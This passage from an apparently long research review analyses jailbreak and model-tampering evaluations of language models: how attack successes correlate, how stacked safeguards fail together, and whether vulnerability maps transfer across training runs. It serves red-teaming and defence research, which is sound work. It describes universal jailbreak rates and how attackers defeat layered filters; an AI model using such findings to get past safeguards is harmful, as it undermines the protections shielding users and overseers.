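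Helm and colleagues measured how much a map loses when it has few dimensions. They gave each new model five test prompts and predicted its overall attack success rate from its position among other models on the map. They compared this prediction with a simpler estimate, the model's own success rate on the five prompts. The average error was 0.5 percentage points lower with a one-dimensional map and 3.1 points lower with eight dimensions. Using 16 dimensions brought no further gain.

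A drawing of a network has a similar problem, because a program has to place the nodes on the page. But the lines are correct wherever the nodes are placed, so readers can ignore the distances and follow the lines, if there are few enough to follow.

### Does the network contain anything new?

Suppose an analyst embeds 1,000 attacks and links every pair that is closer than some cut-off. This network cannot contain information that the embeddings lack, because anyone with the embeddings and the cut-off could rebuild it exactly. The reverse is not possible, since many different sets of embeddings produce the same network. Information theorists call this principle the data processing inequality:

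I(Y; G) ≤ I(Y; E)

E stands for the embeddings, G for the network computed from them, and Y for anything the analyst wants to know, such as which attacks will work on a new model. The mutual information I(Y; G) measures how much knowing G reduces uncertainty about Y. It cannot exceed I(Y; E), because G is computed from E. Communities add no information either, because the analyst computes them from G.

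Such a network may still be easier to read or search. The 5,700 clusters of *WildTeaming at Scale* form about 16 million pairs, but linking each cluster only to its ten nearest neighbours would leave at most 57,000 links. This is a benefit of presentation. A good search tool for the embeddings might offer the same benefit.

Edges based on outcomes add information because an analyst cannot tell from the texts alone which attacks succeed together. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues ran the same attack method on the model Qwen3-8B several times, changing only the helper model that writes the prompts. With two of the helpers, the attack succeeded on 44 and 42 of the same 100 requests, but only 18 requests were in both sets. If the two sets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 18.5 (100 × 0.44 × 0.42). Part of the difference arose because the helpers sometimes refused to write a prompt,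 but the outcomes still differed on 41 of the 77 requests for which neither refused. A taxonomy would put both versions in the same category, but this overlap would not justify linking them in a co-success network based on these requests. This is only one attack on one model, so it does not show that such cases are common.

The value of the extra tests depends on how well text already predicts behaviour. Helm and colleagues compared 11 categories of harmful request, first by how similar the attack texts were and then by how similarly the models' responses to them arranged the models on a map. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.65, so text similarity would account for about 42% of the variation in behaviour (0.65²) if the relation is linear. The figure for attack strategies, rather than categories of request, could be quite different.

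Comparing a network of test results with an embedding of texts is a little unfair, because analysts can embed test results too. Each row of the attack-by-model table is a list of numbers, so it can already be treated as a position in space. A co-success network is computed from these rows, so it cannot contain more information than they do. The important difference is whether a map uses test outcomes, and either kind of map can have nodes and edges.

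A network can show that transfer between two nodes is much stronger in one direction than in the other. Ordinary distances on an embedding map can't represent this difference because they are the same both ways.

### When less detail predicts better

The best reply to the claim that a network adds nothing is that a simplified map may predict better than the full table, because test results are noisy and averaging over a group removes some of the noise. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because it concerns what an analyst could learn with perfect methods.

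Suppose an analyst wants to estimate an attack's success rate on a new model. The attack belongs to a community whose true success rates on that model average 30% and typically differ from this average by 10 percentage points. If the analyst tries the attack five times, the estimate is typically off by 20 points. Averaging the results of ten other attacks in the community, with five tries each, gives an estimate that is typically off by 12 points. With 50 tries per attack, the typical errors are 6 points for the attack's own result and 11 points for the community average. The two methods are equally accurate at about 16 tries per attack.

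Grouping helps only if the members behave alike. If their true rates typically differed from the average by 25 points instead of 10, the community average from five tries each would have a typical error of 27 points, compared with 17 points for the attack's own five tries.

Helm and colleagues found the same shift with models instead of attacks. They combined each new model's own success rate on a few prompts with a prediction from its neighbours on the map, and used the other models to choose the weights. The model's own result received 17% of the weight on average with one prompt and 84% with 50.

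They also tried item response theory, a much simpler method from educational testing that treats each model as a student with a single level of ability and each prompt as a question with its own difficulty. With ten or more prompts, it beat the map alone. Combining it with the map and the model's own result worked better still. At five prompts, the average error was 10.8 percentage points for the combination and 12.5 for item response theory alone.

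Simplification can therefore improve predictions, but taxonomy categories, embedding clusters and a single ability score also simplify. To claim an advantage for networks, researchers have to show that a network's groups predict better than these alternatives.

### Paths, cuts and dependencies

Arrows in a network can show that one weakness lets an attacker reach another, which neither a taxonomy nor distance on an embedding map can express. Computer security specialists use attack graphs to show this. In a common version, each node is something an attacker has gained, such as access to a particular machine, and an arrow means that one gain makes the next possible. The arrows in the MITRE ATT&CK study's network of hacking techniques only show that adversaries who use one technique often use another.

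A path from the attacker's starting point to a target shows that the target is reachable. A cut is a set of nodes or arrows whose removal blocks every such path, so it identifies fixes that would be enough together. By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of arrows whose removal blocks every path equals the largest number of paths that share no arrows. If three paths to a target share no arrows, defenders need to remove at least three arrows to block every path.

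Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, applies a related idea to language models. This doctoral thesis defines a "threat space" with four parts:

- a set of attack types
- a set of specific vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in the model or the system around it
- a relation that records which attack types exploit which vulnerabilities
- a relation that records which vulnerabilities can lead to others

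In one of Maloyan's examples, a vulnerability in the supply chain, which includes the datasets and software that developers take from others, lets an attacker implant a hidden backdoor in a model.

Maloyan derives an order for repairs from the directed graph formed by the relation between vulnerabilities. If the graph has no loops, defenders should begin with the roots, the vulnerabilities that no other vulnerability leads to. Fixing a root also protects against everything that attackers can reach only through it. If the graph has loops, defenders should treat each set of vulnerabilities that all lead to one another as a single unit, start with the units that nothing outside leads to, and fix at least one vulnerability in each to break the loop.

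For example, a first vulnerability might lead to a second and a third, which each lead to a fourth, where the harm occurs. The table shows how many paths to the fourth remain after different fixes. In the middle column, attackers can enter only at the first. In the last column, another attack type also lets them enter directly at the third.

| Vulnerabilities fixed | Paths left, entry at 1 only | Paths left, entry at 1 or 3 |
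|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers can enter only at the first vulnerability, fixing it is enough. With the second entry point, defenders have to fix two of the first three vulnerabilities, including 3, unless they can fix 4 directly. Fixing only 1 and 2 would leave the path from 3 to 4 open. Maloyan also notes that a vulnerability needs its own fix if attackers can reach it another way. A taxonomy could put all four vulnerabilities in sensible categories without showing any of this. An embedding map could show that 2 and 3 have similar descriptions, but not that fixing only one of them leaves the harm reachable.

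A risk score can also easily leave out the graph. Maloyan calculates the risk of an attack type by multiplying the probability of success by the damage for each vulnerability it exploits, then adding the results. This sum uses the relation between attacks and vulnerabilities but not the one between vulnerabilities. In the example, the score for an attack type that exploits only the first vulnerability would omit the harm at the fourth, unless the analyst had already included it in the damage for the first.

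Such graphs are more useful when one successful step gives the attacker something to use in the next, for instance when a model can read outside documents and operate other software. Many chatbot jailbreaks take a single message, so there is no sequence of steps for a defender to interrupt.

Fixes for language models are also often partial. A software patch can remove an arrow completely, whereas Maloyan's defences for models that use outside tools lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% on a benchmark of 847 scenarios. At a 12.4% success rate, an attacker would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries if the tries were independent. Cuts are therefore most useful where developers can switch something off entirely, such as a model's permission to send messages.

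Someone also has to determine which nodes the arrows connect. Maloyan leaves this to security audits of particular systems. Co-success data cannot replace an audit, because attacks on two vulnerabilities may succeed together even if neither vulnerability leads to the other. Hong and colleagues list the weaknesses that each of their 20 attacks plausibly targets, which partly maps the relation between attacks and vulnerabilities. But they inferred these links from the attacks' mechanisms, and they warn that "taxonomy labels alone do not establish causality".

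### A fair contest

Researchers could test whether an undirected network adds useful information beyond a taxonomy or an embedding map by comparing how well each predicts hidden cells in the attack-by-model table. Every method would start from the same baseline, which combines each attack's average success rate with each model's average. One method would then adjust this prediction using other attacks in the same taxonomy category, a second using the attack's nearest neighbours in a text embedding, and a third using the attack's community in a co-success network.

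The invented table of five attacks that introduced these maps shows how the predictions can differ. Suppose the hidden cell is the rate for the fictional scene on fraud requests to Model 2, which is 0.7. A taxonomy that groups the scene with the assumed persona would predict 0.2, the persona's rate in that column. A co-success network would group the scene with the rare language and predict 0.8. The network's prediction is closer, but the table was designed to favour the network.

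For a fair comparison, the analyst would have to build the communities without the hidden cells, or the network would already contain the answers. If the table includes many prompts from one template, they would all have to be hidden together, or any method could copy the result of a near-duplicate. Each method should also be free to choose its level of detail using only the visible cells, because a map with 131 communities can make finer distinctions than a taxonomy with seven families.

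The comparison should also include random groups of the same sizes as the communities, which would show how much of the network's success comes from averaging alone. It should also include a method that compares the rows of the table directly, without drawing edges, which would show whether the network contributes anything beyond the test results.

The outcome would probably depend on which cells are hidden. If the gaps are scattered, the network can use each attack's results on other models. If a whole row is hidden, as for a newly discovered attack, the co-success network has no edges for that attack and cannot make a prediction, but a taxonomy or a text embedding still can. Researchers should also vary the number of visible cells, since simplified maps are most likely to help when data are scarce.

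No study appears to have made this comparison with attack categories and communities. Helm and colleagues come closest, although they predicted models' overall success rates rather than single cells. In place of a taxonomy, they grouped models by provider. With five test prompts, combining the map with the model's own result gave a smaller error than using the average for other models from the same provider.

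They also compared provider and map position as guides to choosing a defence, in this case an example of a refusal placed before each prompt. For each of 30 models, they borrowed a defence that worked well on another model, either one from the same provider or the nearest one on the map. When a judge that looks for refusal phrases scored the results, the nearest model's defence lowered attack success by 32.7 percentage points and the same-provider model's by 28.6. The gap was much smaller when a language model was the judge, with reductions of 22.1 and 21.2 points.

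The data for a contest between attacks already exist. Hong and colleagues have released results for 16 attacks on each of their 11 models, using the same 100 requests, which gives up to 17,600 outcomes. But 16 attacks are very few for finding communities, and one of their four categories contains only one attack. Chang and colleagues tried 1,212 prompts on 150 models, which fills 181,800 cells. But those models all come from closely related training runs, so their hidden cells may be much easier to predict than those of models from different companies.

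## Which attacks and safeguards fail together, and why?

Attacks may succeed on the same requests because they exploit the same weakness, in which case a single fix might stop them all. But they can also succeed together for reasons unrelated to how they work, such as when a model will answer a request almost regardless of how the user asks. Researchers have begun to separate these explanations for both attacks and safeguards (the filters and other defences that developers place around a model).

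### How correlation changes joint failure

Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of stacking depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, the same rate as a single safeguard.

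Most real cases lie in between. For two safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that a prompt gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of prompts that get past each safeguard, and ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' successes and failures on the same prompts. Suppose each safeguard lets through 30% of prompts. With ρ = 0, 9% get past both. With ρ = 0.5, 19.5% do (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195), more than twice as many. The second safeguard still stops 35% of the prompts that get past the first. The same formula applies to two attacks on one model if p₁ and p₂ are their success rates.

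The correlation between two attacks' successes cannot reach 1 when their success rates differ. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the maximum as √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate. For attacks that succeed 3% and 72% of the time, the maximum is 0.11, even if the weaker attack works only where the stronger one does. A network that links only attacks correlated above 0.3 could therefore never link these two.

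### Four explanations for a correlation

When attacks succeed together, the explanation that matters most to a developer is a shared weakness. For example, two role-play attacks may both work because the safety training included few fictional requests.

Differences in difficulty between requests can produce the same correlation. Suppose two attacks exploit unrelated weaknesses, but each succeeds 95% of the time on 70 easy requests and 20% of the time on 30 hard ones. On average, both succeed on 64% of the requests, compared with the 53% expected from their overall success rates if they were independent. The correlation is 0.59 across all requests but zero within each group. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. According to Yang, Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently written programs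 fail together.

Using the same judge for two attacks can also make their results correlate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automated judges on responses that people had already labelled. On one set of 330 responses, none of them refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench test set agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but the published figures imply that about 30 of the 85 responses it counted as successes were failures. If a judge misreads answers to particular requests, it adds false successes to every attack's results on those requests. For example, if two attacks never work and the judge wrongly accepts a random 40% of the answers to half of the requests, both attacks would appear to succeed 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25.

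Finally, some correlations arise by chance, especially when an analyst compares many pairs. If a tester tries two unrelated attacks on the same 100 requests, the correlation between their results typically differs from zero by about 0.1.

### Eleven attacks on 65 versions of one model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether different attacks succeed on the same models. They used eight methods to make one open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, unlearn hazardous biology. Eight checkpoints (saved versions) from each method, plus one version that another team had released, gave them 65 models.

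The study tested 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the input, while six tampered with the model by altering its internal activations or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The score for each attack was the rise in the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge. The scores therefore measure recovered knowledge rather than compliance with harmful requests.

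The results form a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. Principal component analysis summarizes the table with weighted mixtures of its columns, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as one mixture can, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. Three components explained 89% of the variation, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

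The 89% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because attacks with large effects can dominate the components. The paper describes centring the columns but not rescaling them to the same spread. Among the best checkpoints from the eight methods, the strongest input attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, and the strongest tampering attack by 8 to 47. If the scores of two attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points, those of the other nine had a standard deviation of 3, and all eleven were unrelated, three components would still explain 86% of the variation. The 65 models are also less varied than their number suggests, since most come from eight training runs.

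The study's clusters are more informative because they use correlations, which do not depend on the size of an attack's effect. Attacks with similar algorithms tended to group together, but sorting attacks by algorithm would reproduce only part of the clustering. Fine-tuning a model on harmless text and deleting some of its weights both behaved like certain input attacks, although they work in very different ways. The attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology texts differed considerably from one another.

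Evidence also suggests that the attacks do not all measure the same thing. Che and colleagues used the results of other attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack would work on each model. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using input attacks alone and 0.83 using both input and tampering attacks. The best sets of predictors typically included attacks from several families.

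In a parallel test of jailbreaks on nine models, three components explained 96% of the variation. An analysis of nine models can have at most eight components, so a high figure is less surprising there. One of the nine had been trained to comply with harmful requests, and its difference from the others may account for much of the variation.

Both percentages measure variation between models, not the number of weaknesses. A weakness that was equally serious in all 65 models would not appear in any component, so three components could describe how the models differ while missing many flaws they share.

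Results from a wider range of models make a single shared weakness less plausible. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 attacks on 10 models with one judge. Every attack had a success rate of at least 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On newer and stronger models, success was extremely uneven, and some attacks with low average success were still very effective against particular models. A general lack of protection may explain the correlations among attacks on models like GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it can't explain isolated failures on the stronger models.

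### Experts and random combinations

If attacks exploited many unrelated weaknesses, we might expect experts to find some that random combinations miss. The research organization FAR.AI compared expert and random combinations in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, 23 of which were core strategies that could carry a harmful request on their own. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. Both sets were spread roughly evenly over the 23 core strategies.

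The researchers tried the combinations on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. Random assembly produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's combinations included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

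Timm and colleagues calculated average success rates for the two weaker models in each of the five domains. The expert's combinations succeeded more often than the random ones, but the ten pairs of model and domain ranked in nearly the same order under both (the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). The researchers conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover different kinds of vulnerability.

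This suggests that there are far fewer distinct weaknesses than successful combinations. Hundreds of successful combinations can exploit the same gap in a model's defences with different wording and formatting. But the correlation doesn't show how many gaps there are, because it compares domains rather than individual attacks. If random combinations succeeded in a domain with one strategy and the expert succeeded with another, both averages would rise, and the two rankings could still agree.

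A filter in front of the model could also produce this agreement. When the researchers sent requests without any jailbreak, the providers' systems rejected 81% to 100% of the biology requests to these two models before the model answered. In the other domains, they rejected at most 39%. Random combinations produced no universal jailbreak in biology for either model. Such a filter blocks any attack it recognizes, whichever weakness the attack targets, so it can put biology near the bottom of both rankings. The two sets also used the same building blocks, requests and judges, so the test could not have revealed a weakness that needs a building block outside the 67.

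The report offers one way to count successes while discounting near-copies. It measures the overlap of two combinations by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, after setting aside any that every combination contains. The effective number of successes is

N = (Σ w_v)² / Σ w_u w_v ρ_uv

The sum in the denominator runs over all pairs of combinations u and v, including each combination paired with itself. The weight w_v depends on how reliably combination v works, and ρ_uv is the overlap of u and v. Ten equally reliable combinations with no overlap count as ten. If each pair overlaps by half, the denominator is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, and the ten count as 100/55, or about 1.8. With the same overlap, 385 combinations would count as about 2.

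Timm and colleagues use this correction to estimate how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. The correction is based only on the ingredients, so it does not count weaknesses. Two combinations could share most of their ingredients and still succeed on different requests, and two with no ingredients in common could exploit the same flaw. In network terms, the correction uses similarity edges, but counting weaknesses requires co-success edges.

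### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured more directly how much failures overlap. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to attack. One was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or harmful. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's activations. The others were two text filters, an added instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and a method that takes a vote over several slightly altered copies of each prompt. They then used an automated search to try to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, and repeated it for a total of three runs from different random starting points.

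They argue that people often confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap by request | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether the same requests can get past both |
| Overlap by prompt | Send the same prompts to both safeguards | Whether both fail on the same input |
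| Success against the stack | Attack all the safeguards working together | What an attacker achieves in practice |

The joint-failure formula concerns overlap by prompt. Overlap by request can be much higher, because an attacker may get the same request past one safeguard with one prompt and past a second safeguard with another, even if each safeguard would have blocked the prompt that got past the other. Neither overlap determines success against the stack, since some safeguards change the prompt or the response before the next one receives it.

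### A baseline from repeated runs

The six safeguards other than the guard model form 15 pairs, whose overlap by request ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. This overlap alone is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because the researchers found similar agreement without any safeguards. They ran the search three times on the model with no safeguards, and agreement between two of those runs averaged 0.620.

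Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded the baseline correlation between two runs on the undefended model, by at most 0.026. This difference is too small to distinguish from noise, because the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore cannot attribute the overlap to any similarity between two safeguards, although a correlation of 0.6 is still far from independence.

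The low correlations in the six pairs that include the guard model, 0.014 to 0.110, are not good evidence that it fails on different requests from the other safeguards. The guard model let through only 3% of attacks, while the others let through 65% to 75%. At those rates, Yang's formula gives a maximum correlation of 0.10 to 0.13. The guard model's correlation with one of the text filters was 0.110, about the highest possible, so the few requests that got past the guard model almost always got past that filter too.

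A baseline needs several runs. On a second model, Llama 2 7B, two runs gave a baseline of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. With a third run, the average baseline fell to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded it. The three estimates, one for each pair of runs, ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which is too wide for a useful comparison. Without safeguards, Llama 2 complied with only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few changed outcomes could shift the correlation a lot.

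The judge also added some noise, changing its verdict on success in 4.7% of pairs of calls on the same response. Two sets of verdicts on identical responses correlated at 0.926, so differences between search runs explain more of the disagreement than the judge does. The judge refused to rate 240 of 8,003 responses, most of which a second judge counted as successful attacks. Treating those refusals as failed attacks would have raised the baseline from 0.620 to 0.685. A person relabelled many of the disputed responses, and with those labels none of the 15 pairs exceeded the baseline.

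### How much does request difficulty explain?

The baseline is high partly because every run uses the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect of difficulty by calculating how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, then comparing requests of similar difficulty. This reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model in which safeguards share only the difficulty of the requests predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

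Neither percentage holds for every model and attack. The first method gave 34% on Llama 2, where far fewer requests succeeded, and 48% on Vicuna with a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. The measure of difficulty is also coarse. Each request was run three times without a safeguard, so its success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and requests with the same rate may still differ in difficulty. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.171 may come from these differences.

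Two safeguards can also appear to share a weakness because neither blocks anything. When the researchers sent the same 800 prompts to every safeguard, one text filter and one probe blocked none of them. Both results therefore described the undefended model, and the two safeguards had an overlap by prompt of exactly 1, which would normally suggest a shared weakness. The researchers noticed this because they had also sent the prompts to the model without safeguards. The same could happen in a network of attacks. Two templates that add nothing to a plain request would succeed on the same requests, so a strong edge would connect them even though neither has any effect.

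The measurements on single safeguards were also a poor guide to how the full stack performed. The six safeguards other than the guard model each let through 65% to 75% of attacks. If their failures were independent, about 14% of attacks would get past all six. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, the same request got past all six on 47% of attempts. Attacks on the six together succeeded on 57% of attempts. A network built from pairs of safeguards might therefore miss effects that appear only when several interact.

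Results can also depend on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of the search's attacks but 19% of those from the language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though that model tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. An edge between two safeguards or two attacks therefore describes them only under the conditions tested.

### Safeguards that fail on different cases

Difficult requests do not make every pair of safeguards fail together. Yang studied checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors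 were independent.

All these checks were applied to the same actions, so the kind of check mattered, and the difficulty of the actions alone cannot explain why two judges overlapped so much more than a judge and a list of rules. The company that made the judge made little difference, as judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those from the same company. Improving one check did not necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules reduced the list's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

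The contrast was weaker on risky code samples collected by another team, where pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap. No attacker in this study adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that avoid them all.

Yang also tried to estimate how much of the overlap between judges came from the difficulty of the action, measured by how many other checks missed it. The estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which other checks were included and whether passing an action to a human counted as a miss.

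### What a co-success edge needs

These results suggest that, before searching a co-success network for communities, the analyst should run each attack several times to measure how consistent its results are, and should remove the effect of request difficulty from the correlations, as Chang and colleagues do. The raw results of 25 unrelated attacks on the easy and hard requests described earlier would correlate at about 0.59, so a cut-off of 0.5 would link nearly all 300 pairs. An algorithm would then put the attacks in one community, although they share no weakness.

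How well an attack's results agree across repeated runs shows roughly how strongly it can correlate with other attacks, because two different attacks will rarely agree much better than repeated runs of each. An attack whose results change from run to run will have weak edges even to others that exploit the same flaw. This self-agreement plays a slightly different role from the undefended baseline in the safeguards study. The following figures are invented.

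| Comparison | Raw correlation | After removing difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A, two runs | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Attack B, two runs | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Attack C, two runs | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| A with B | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| A with C | 0.56 | 0.27 |

The raw correlations of A with B and of A with C are almost equal. After the correction, A's agreement with itself is still 0.30, which means it has a repeatable pattern that difficulty does not explain. C shares nearly all of that pattern and B shares almost none, so only A and C should be linked. If A's agreement with itself had also fallen to zero, there would be no repeatable pattern to support an edge.

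The measure of difficulty should leave out both attacks in the pair, as Yang did with safeguards. The remaining attacks can still bias this measure. If 20 of the 25 attacks in a collection use role play, the requests that look easy will mostly be those on which role play works. Correcting for difficulty would then remove the shared weakness that the analyst is trying to find. Using a similar number of attacks from each strategy reduces this problem.

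Another option is to measure difficulty without a jailbreak, by sending each plain request many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 and used a language model to judge the responses. No request succeeded when sent once, but half succeeded at least once in 100 responses. Repetition can therefore reveal differences between requests that look equally hard after one attempt. However, a request that is hard when asked plainly may become easy under most attacks, so this measure could correct too little for difficulty.

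An edge that survives both corrections may still come from a shared judge. Scoring the responses with a different kind of judge would help rule this out. A developer could then train the model against A alone and test all three attacks again. If A and C exploit the same weakness and B does not, C should become less effective, and B's effectiveness should change much less.

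## Does a map made on one model hold for another?

A map of attacks takes thousands of tests to build, and developers release new models every few months. If each new model fails on different attacks, they have to build a new map each time. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues studied the simplest version of this problem by comparing models from repeated runs of the same training to see whether the same jailbreaks worked on them.

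### The same training, repeated

Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models, which had finished pretraining but had no safety training. The models came from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes (bodies of text that differ in their sources, filtering and mixing). For each recipe, they took three models of one billion parameters whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the text. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 150 models.

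Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses in total. The prompts were the 1,212 from HarmBench and 2,000 from WildJailbreak.

The repeated answers are necessary because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the average rate at which refusal decisions flipped between random seeds was 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1, the setting that Chang and colleagues used. Even 20 answers leave some error. If a model's true compliance rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate is typically off by 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues correct for this by calculating

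r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between the vulnerability profiles of models a and b, and the reliabilities ρ_a and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's profile is across its own responses. The researchers estimate reliability by correlating the profile from a model's odd-numbered responses with the profile from its even-numbered ones. Each half has only ten responses per prompt, so they use the formula 2h/(1 + h) to convert this correlation, h, into an estimate for all 20. In one group of twelve models, reliabilities were about 0.945, and models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930. Their corrected correlation is therefore 0.930/0.945, or 0.984.

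The table gives the corrected correlations for all 150 models. The last column shows how many of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten also broke the other model that often.

| What two models share | Pairs | Average correlation | Range | Reliable prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966–0.994 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716–0.857 | 60.9% |
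| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456–0.863 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the average correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

Retraining a model from the same seed does not reproduce the original map. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its own seed, and after safety training the three versions correlated at only 0.844. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and in a separate test, runs with identical settings differed slightly after the first training step. Whether a map holds for another model therefore depends on whether the two models share the same pretraining run.

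### How often a model fails, and on which prompts

The data recipe affects how often a model fails more than it affects which prompts break it. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe, and they depend on the judge. With another judge, the data recipe accounted for 23% and the pretraining run for 49%.

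Even a comparison of averages can mislead when it uses only one model per recipe. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' six-model averages.

Strong prompts remain fairly strong on other models, but their order can change. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run of the same recipe, where they succeeded about 7% less often. The same template ranked first among the 91 HarmBench templates on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs that shared only the data recipe. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run. Leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time on a model from a different run.

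Few prompts work reliably on every model. Of the 3,212 prompts, 151 (4.7%) broke each of twelve models trained with the same recipe at least 90% of the time. Only about 0.4% broke each of the 150 models that often.

### What happens to edges between attacks

Models agree partly because strong templates and easy requests affect them all. When Chang and colleagues subtracted template strength and request difficulty from the HarmBench results, the correlation was still 0.946 between models from the same pretraining run, but it fell to 0.421 between models that shared only a data recipe and to 0.365 between models that shared neither. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

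A co-success edge should depend on this remainder. The following invented example shows why such an edge might not survive a new pretraining run.

| Template | Run 1, fraud | Run 1, hacking | Run 2, fraud | Run 2, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All four templates succeed half the time in both runs, and the two requests are equally difficult, so a ranking of templates or requests would be the same for both models. But A succeeds together with B in the first run and with C in the second, so the networks have different edges. The example is more extreme than the real data, because the remainders of these two runs have a correlation of 0, compared with 0.421 in the real data.

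Chang and colleagues did not draw edges between attacks, and their data could hardly support edges even for a single model. Each template appears with about 13 of the 300 requests on average, so if the requests were assigned at random, two templates would share fewer than one request on average. Their result gives strong reason to expect that many edges would change between models, but it doesn't show how many.

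They also found part of the cause inside the models. A "refusal direction" is a pattern in a model's activations that accompanies refusal, and each prompt triggers it to a different degree. The researchers adjusted one model so that each prompt triggered the pattern as strongly as it did in a model from another run. Models from different runs are less alike than models from the same run, and the adjustment closed 49% of that gap. When the researchers assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike. The test covered only one data recipe, but it suggests that much of the difference between runs comes from how strongly each prompt triggers the refusal direction.

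### Profiles as fingerprints

A vulnerability profile is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run behind a model. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched each run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average.

The data recipe was much harder to identify. When the reference profiles came from other runs of each recipe, the method identified the right recipe for 24 of 50 models (48%), compared with the 4% expected from guessing. The other 26 looked more like models trained on different text.

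### When the safety training changes

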